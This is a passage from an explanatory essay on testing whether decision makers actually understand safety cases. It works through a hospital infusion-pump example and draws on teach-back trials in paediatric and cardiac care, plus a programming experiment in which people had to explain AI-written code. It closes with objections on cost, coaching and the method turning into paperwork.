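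The registers contain six unresolved gaps that the decision depended on. Besides the 1 in 10,000 figure, they include how well the new code checks would perform and what a delay would cost. Under the method's rules, a real decision maker would have had to deal with these gaps before going ahead. It is a good sign that people recorded them. However, the member who studied the choice of frame listed none, although the team had not compared the cost of the safeguards with the expected gain in productivity. An empty register can mean that someone understands everything or that they have not looked very hard.

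The trial has serious limits. The authors tested their own method on a company they invented, without a comparison group using an ordinary safety case. Each of the four members studied one object of understanding, but a real decision maker would need to cover all four. They did not assess residual doubt and confidence because the case was too immature, and they could not weigh evidence for the new safeguards because nobody had gathered any.

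The trial's main limitation, which Barrett and colleagues state clearly, is that nobody took the tests. The trial shows that people can design such tests and that designing them can reveal gaps, but not that a person who passes understands the system better than one who fails. The summary also overstates how complete the set is. It mentions tests of all five abilities on all four objects, but the appendix lists the test of revising the safety justification as "not yet developed".

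### What similar tests have achieved elsewhere

One of these tests is teach-back, which doctors and nurses have used for years. A patient or parent repeats medical instructions in their own words, or demonstrates a skill such as filling a syringe. If they get something wrong, the doctor or nurse explains it and checks again.

*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviews nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that parents and other carers measured children's medicines more accurately and safely, and the reviewers rated the evidence for this as moderate certainty. Knowledge of medicines and safe doses improved somewhat, but the evidence was of low certainty. Results for asthma, diabetes and carers' confidence in their own abilities were more mixed.

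This is encouraging for the pump because the hospital wants to prevent wrong doses. But the trials usually combined teach-back with other help. In one, parents also received plain-language instructions and a standard syringe, and the syringe could improve accuracy even if the parents understood no more than before. None of the main results had a low risk of bias. Şenol and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of randomised trials in which the effects on knowledge varied, though patients' confidence and some health habits improved.

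Studies of heart patients show that correct answers to questions testing understanding may not lead to better outcomes. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a review of published studies, describes a heart failure programme in which the share of patients readmitted to hospital within 30 days fell from 27.0 to 10.2 per cent. Teach-back was only one part of that programme, so it may account for only part of the fall. In a study by White and colleagues, patients who answered teach-back questions correctly were not significantly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days (p = 0.775).

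This result shows that a correct answer on one day is weak evidence about what happens later. Teach-back may still be useful, because returning to hospital also depends on many other things, including how ill the patient is. A director might explain the danger of stronger bags correctly at the approval meeting and forget it by the time the pharmacy changes supplier. The hospital could repeat the question when the supplier changes, and authorize the pharmacist to stop the pumps in the meantime.

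Teach-back also differs from an exam because it checks whether the nurse explained the medicine clearly, not whether the parent is clever. A hospital could use the same approach with safety cases. If three directors in a row cannot explain the page on concentration, somebody should rewrite it.

The programming experiment that measured epistemic debt came even closer to designed friction by requiring one group to explain the AI's code. That group did much better than people with free use of the same AI, but 10 of its 26 members still could not repair the planted fault, even though the marking model had accepted their explanations. An accepted explanation is therefore far from proof that someone can act on what they have explained.

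Sankaranarayanan recorded 412 attempts at 172 points where the software required an explanation, or about 2.4 attempts per point. People most often passed on their second attempt, after receiving guiding questions from the marking model. If an examiner had accepted their first answers, many would have gone on with code they could not yet explain, so the director's examiner needs a follow-up question ready.

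In the group that had to explain the code, 72 per cent initially called the requirement annoying or an obstacle. But 64 per cent of those who repaired the fault said having to explain the code was the only reason they knew where to look. They said this afterwards and may be mistaken, though the difference in repair rates gives their view some support. The group explained the code piece by piece while building the program, so the experiment is better evidence for short tests during the work than for one large test just before approval.

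### Cost, coaching and another form to fill in

The obvious objection is that this would take too long. If each of the 20 combinations took an hour of the director's time and an hour of an examiner's, a single approval would use 40 hours, not counting the time to prepare questions. Directors approve many things, and most hospitals would reasonably decline to do this for every approval.

Barrett and colleagues reply that people should do only as much as the decision requires. Their team stopped developing parts of the argument once it found serious defeaters against them, and looked for another approach. A hospital could use the register in the same way and test only what its decision depends on. For the pump, the director would spend three hours: half an hour on an explanation, an hour on predictions and 90 minutes searching for planted errors. That seems reasonable for a device that could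 kill someone, but nobody has measured how much work the full method takes in a real organisation.

Coaching is a more difficult problem. An assistant who knows the questions can prepare the director for them. This does no harm if the director learns what a double-strength bag does because the question might come up, since the hospital wants the director to know that. It is a problem if the director memorises only that answer and could not handle a half-strength bag, which would give a patient too little of the drug. Examiners can make memorising answers harder by changing the questions each time and keeping the number of planted errors secret. They also need to know the system well enough to invent good questions, so the hospital needs an expert for this as well.

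The examiner may also be reluctant to fail their boss, as when a junior pharmacist marks the medical director's answers. Barrett and colleagues leave open who should evaluate a decision maker and how strictly. An examiner from another hospital would have less to fear, and the hospital could keep the director's original answers for an inspector to read later.

The final objection is that organisations will turn the Personal Understanding Statement into paperwork. The Nimrod team had a safety management plan and did not follow it. A director could ask an assistant or a language model to write a thoughtful Statement that admits a few gaps and some unease, then sign it without reading it. People at the hospital might then mistake the document for evidence that the director understands the system.

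Barrett and colleagues recommend using the Statement throughout a project, so that it does not become one more document to sign at the end. They also see tests of grasp as a defence against documents that AI has made easy to accept and hard to question. The tests provide some protection, because the director has to answer the pharmacist's questions in person and cannot have an AI model do it, but the Statement itself provides much less. A hospital could therefore try the method without the full Statement. It could ask the director to explain the pump to a nurse, make six written predictions and keep a one-page register, and then check whether any of the answers had changed what the director would approve.
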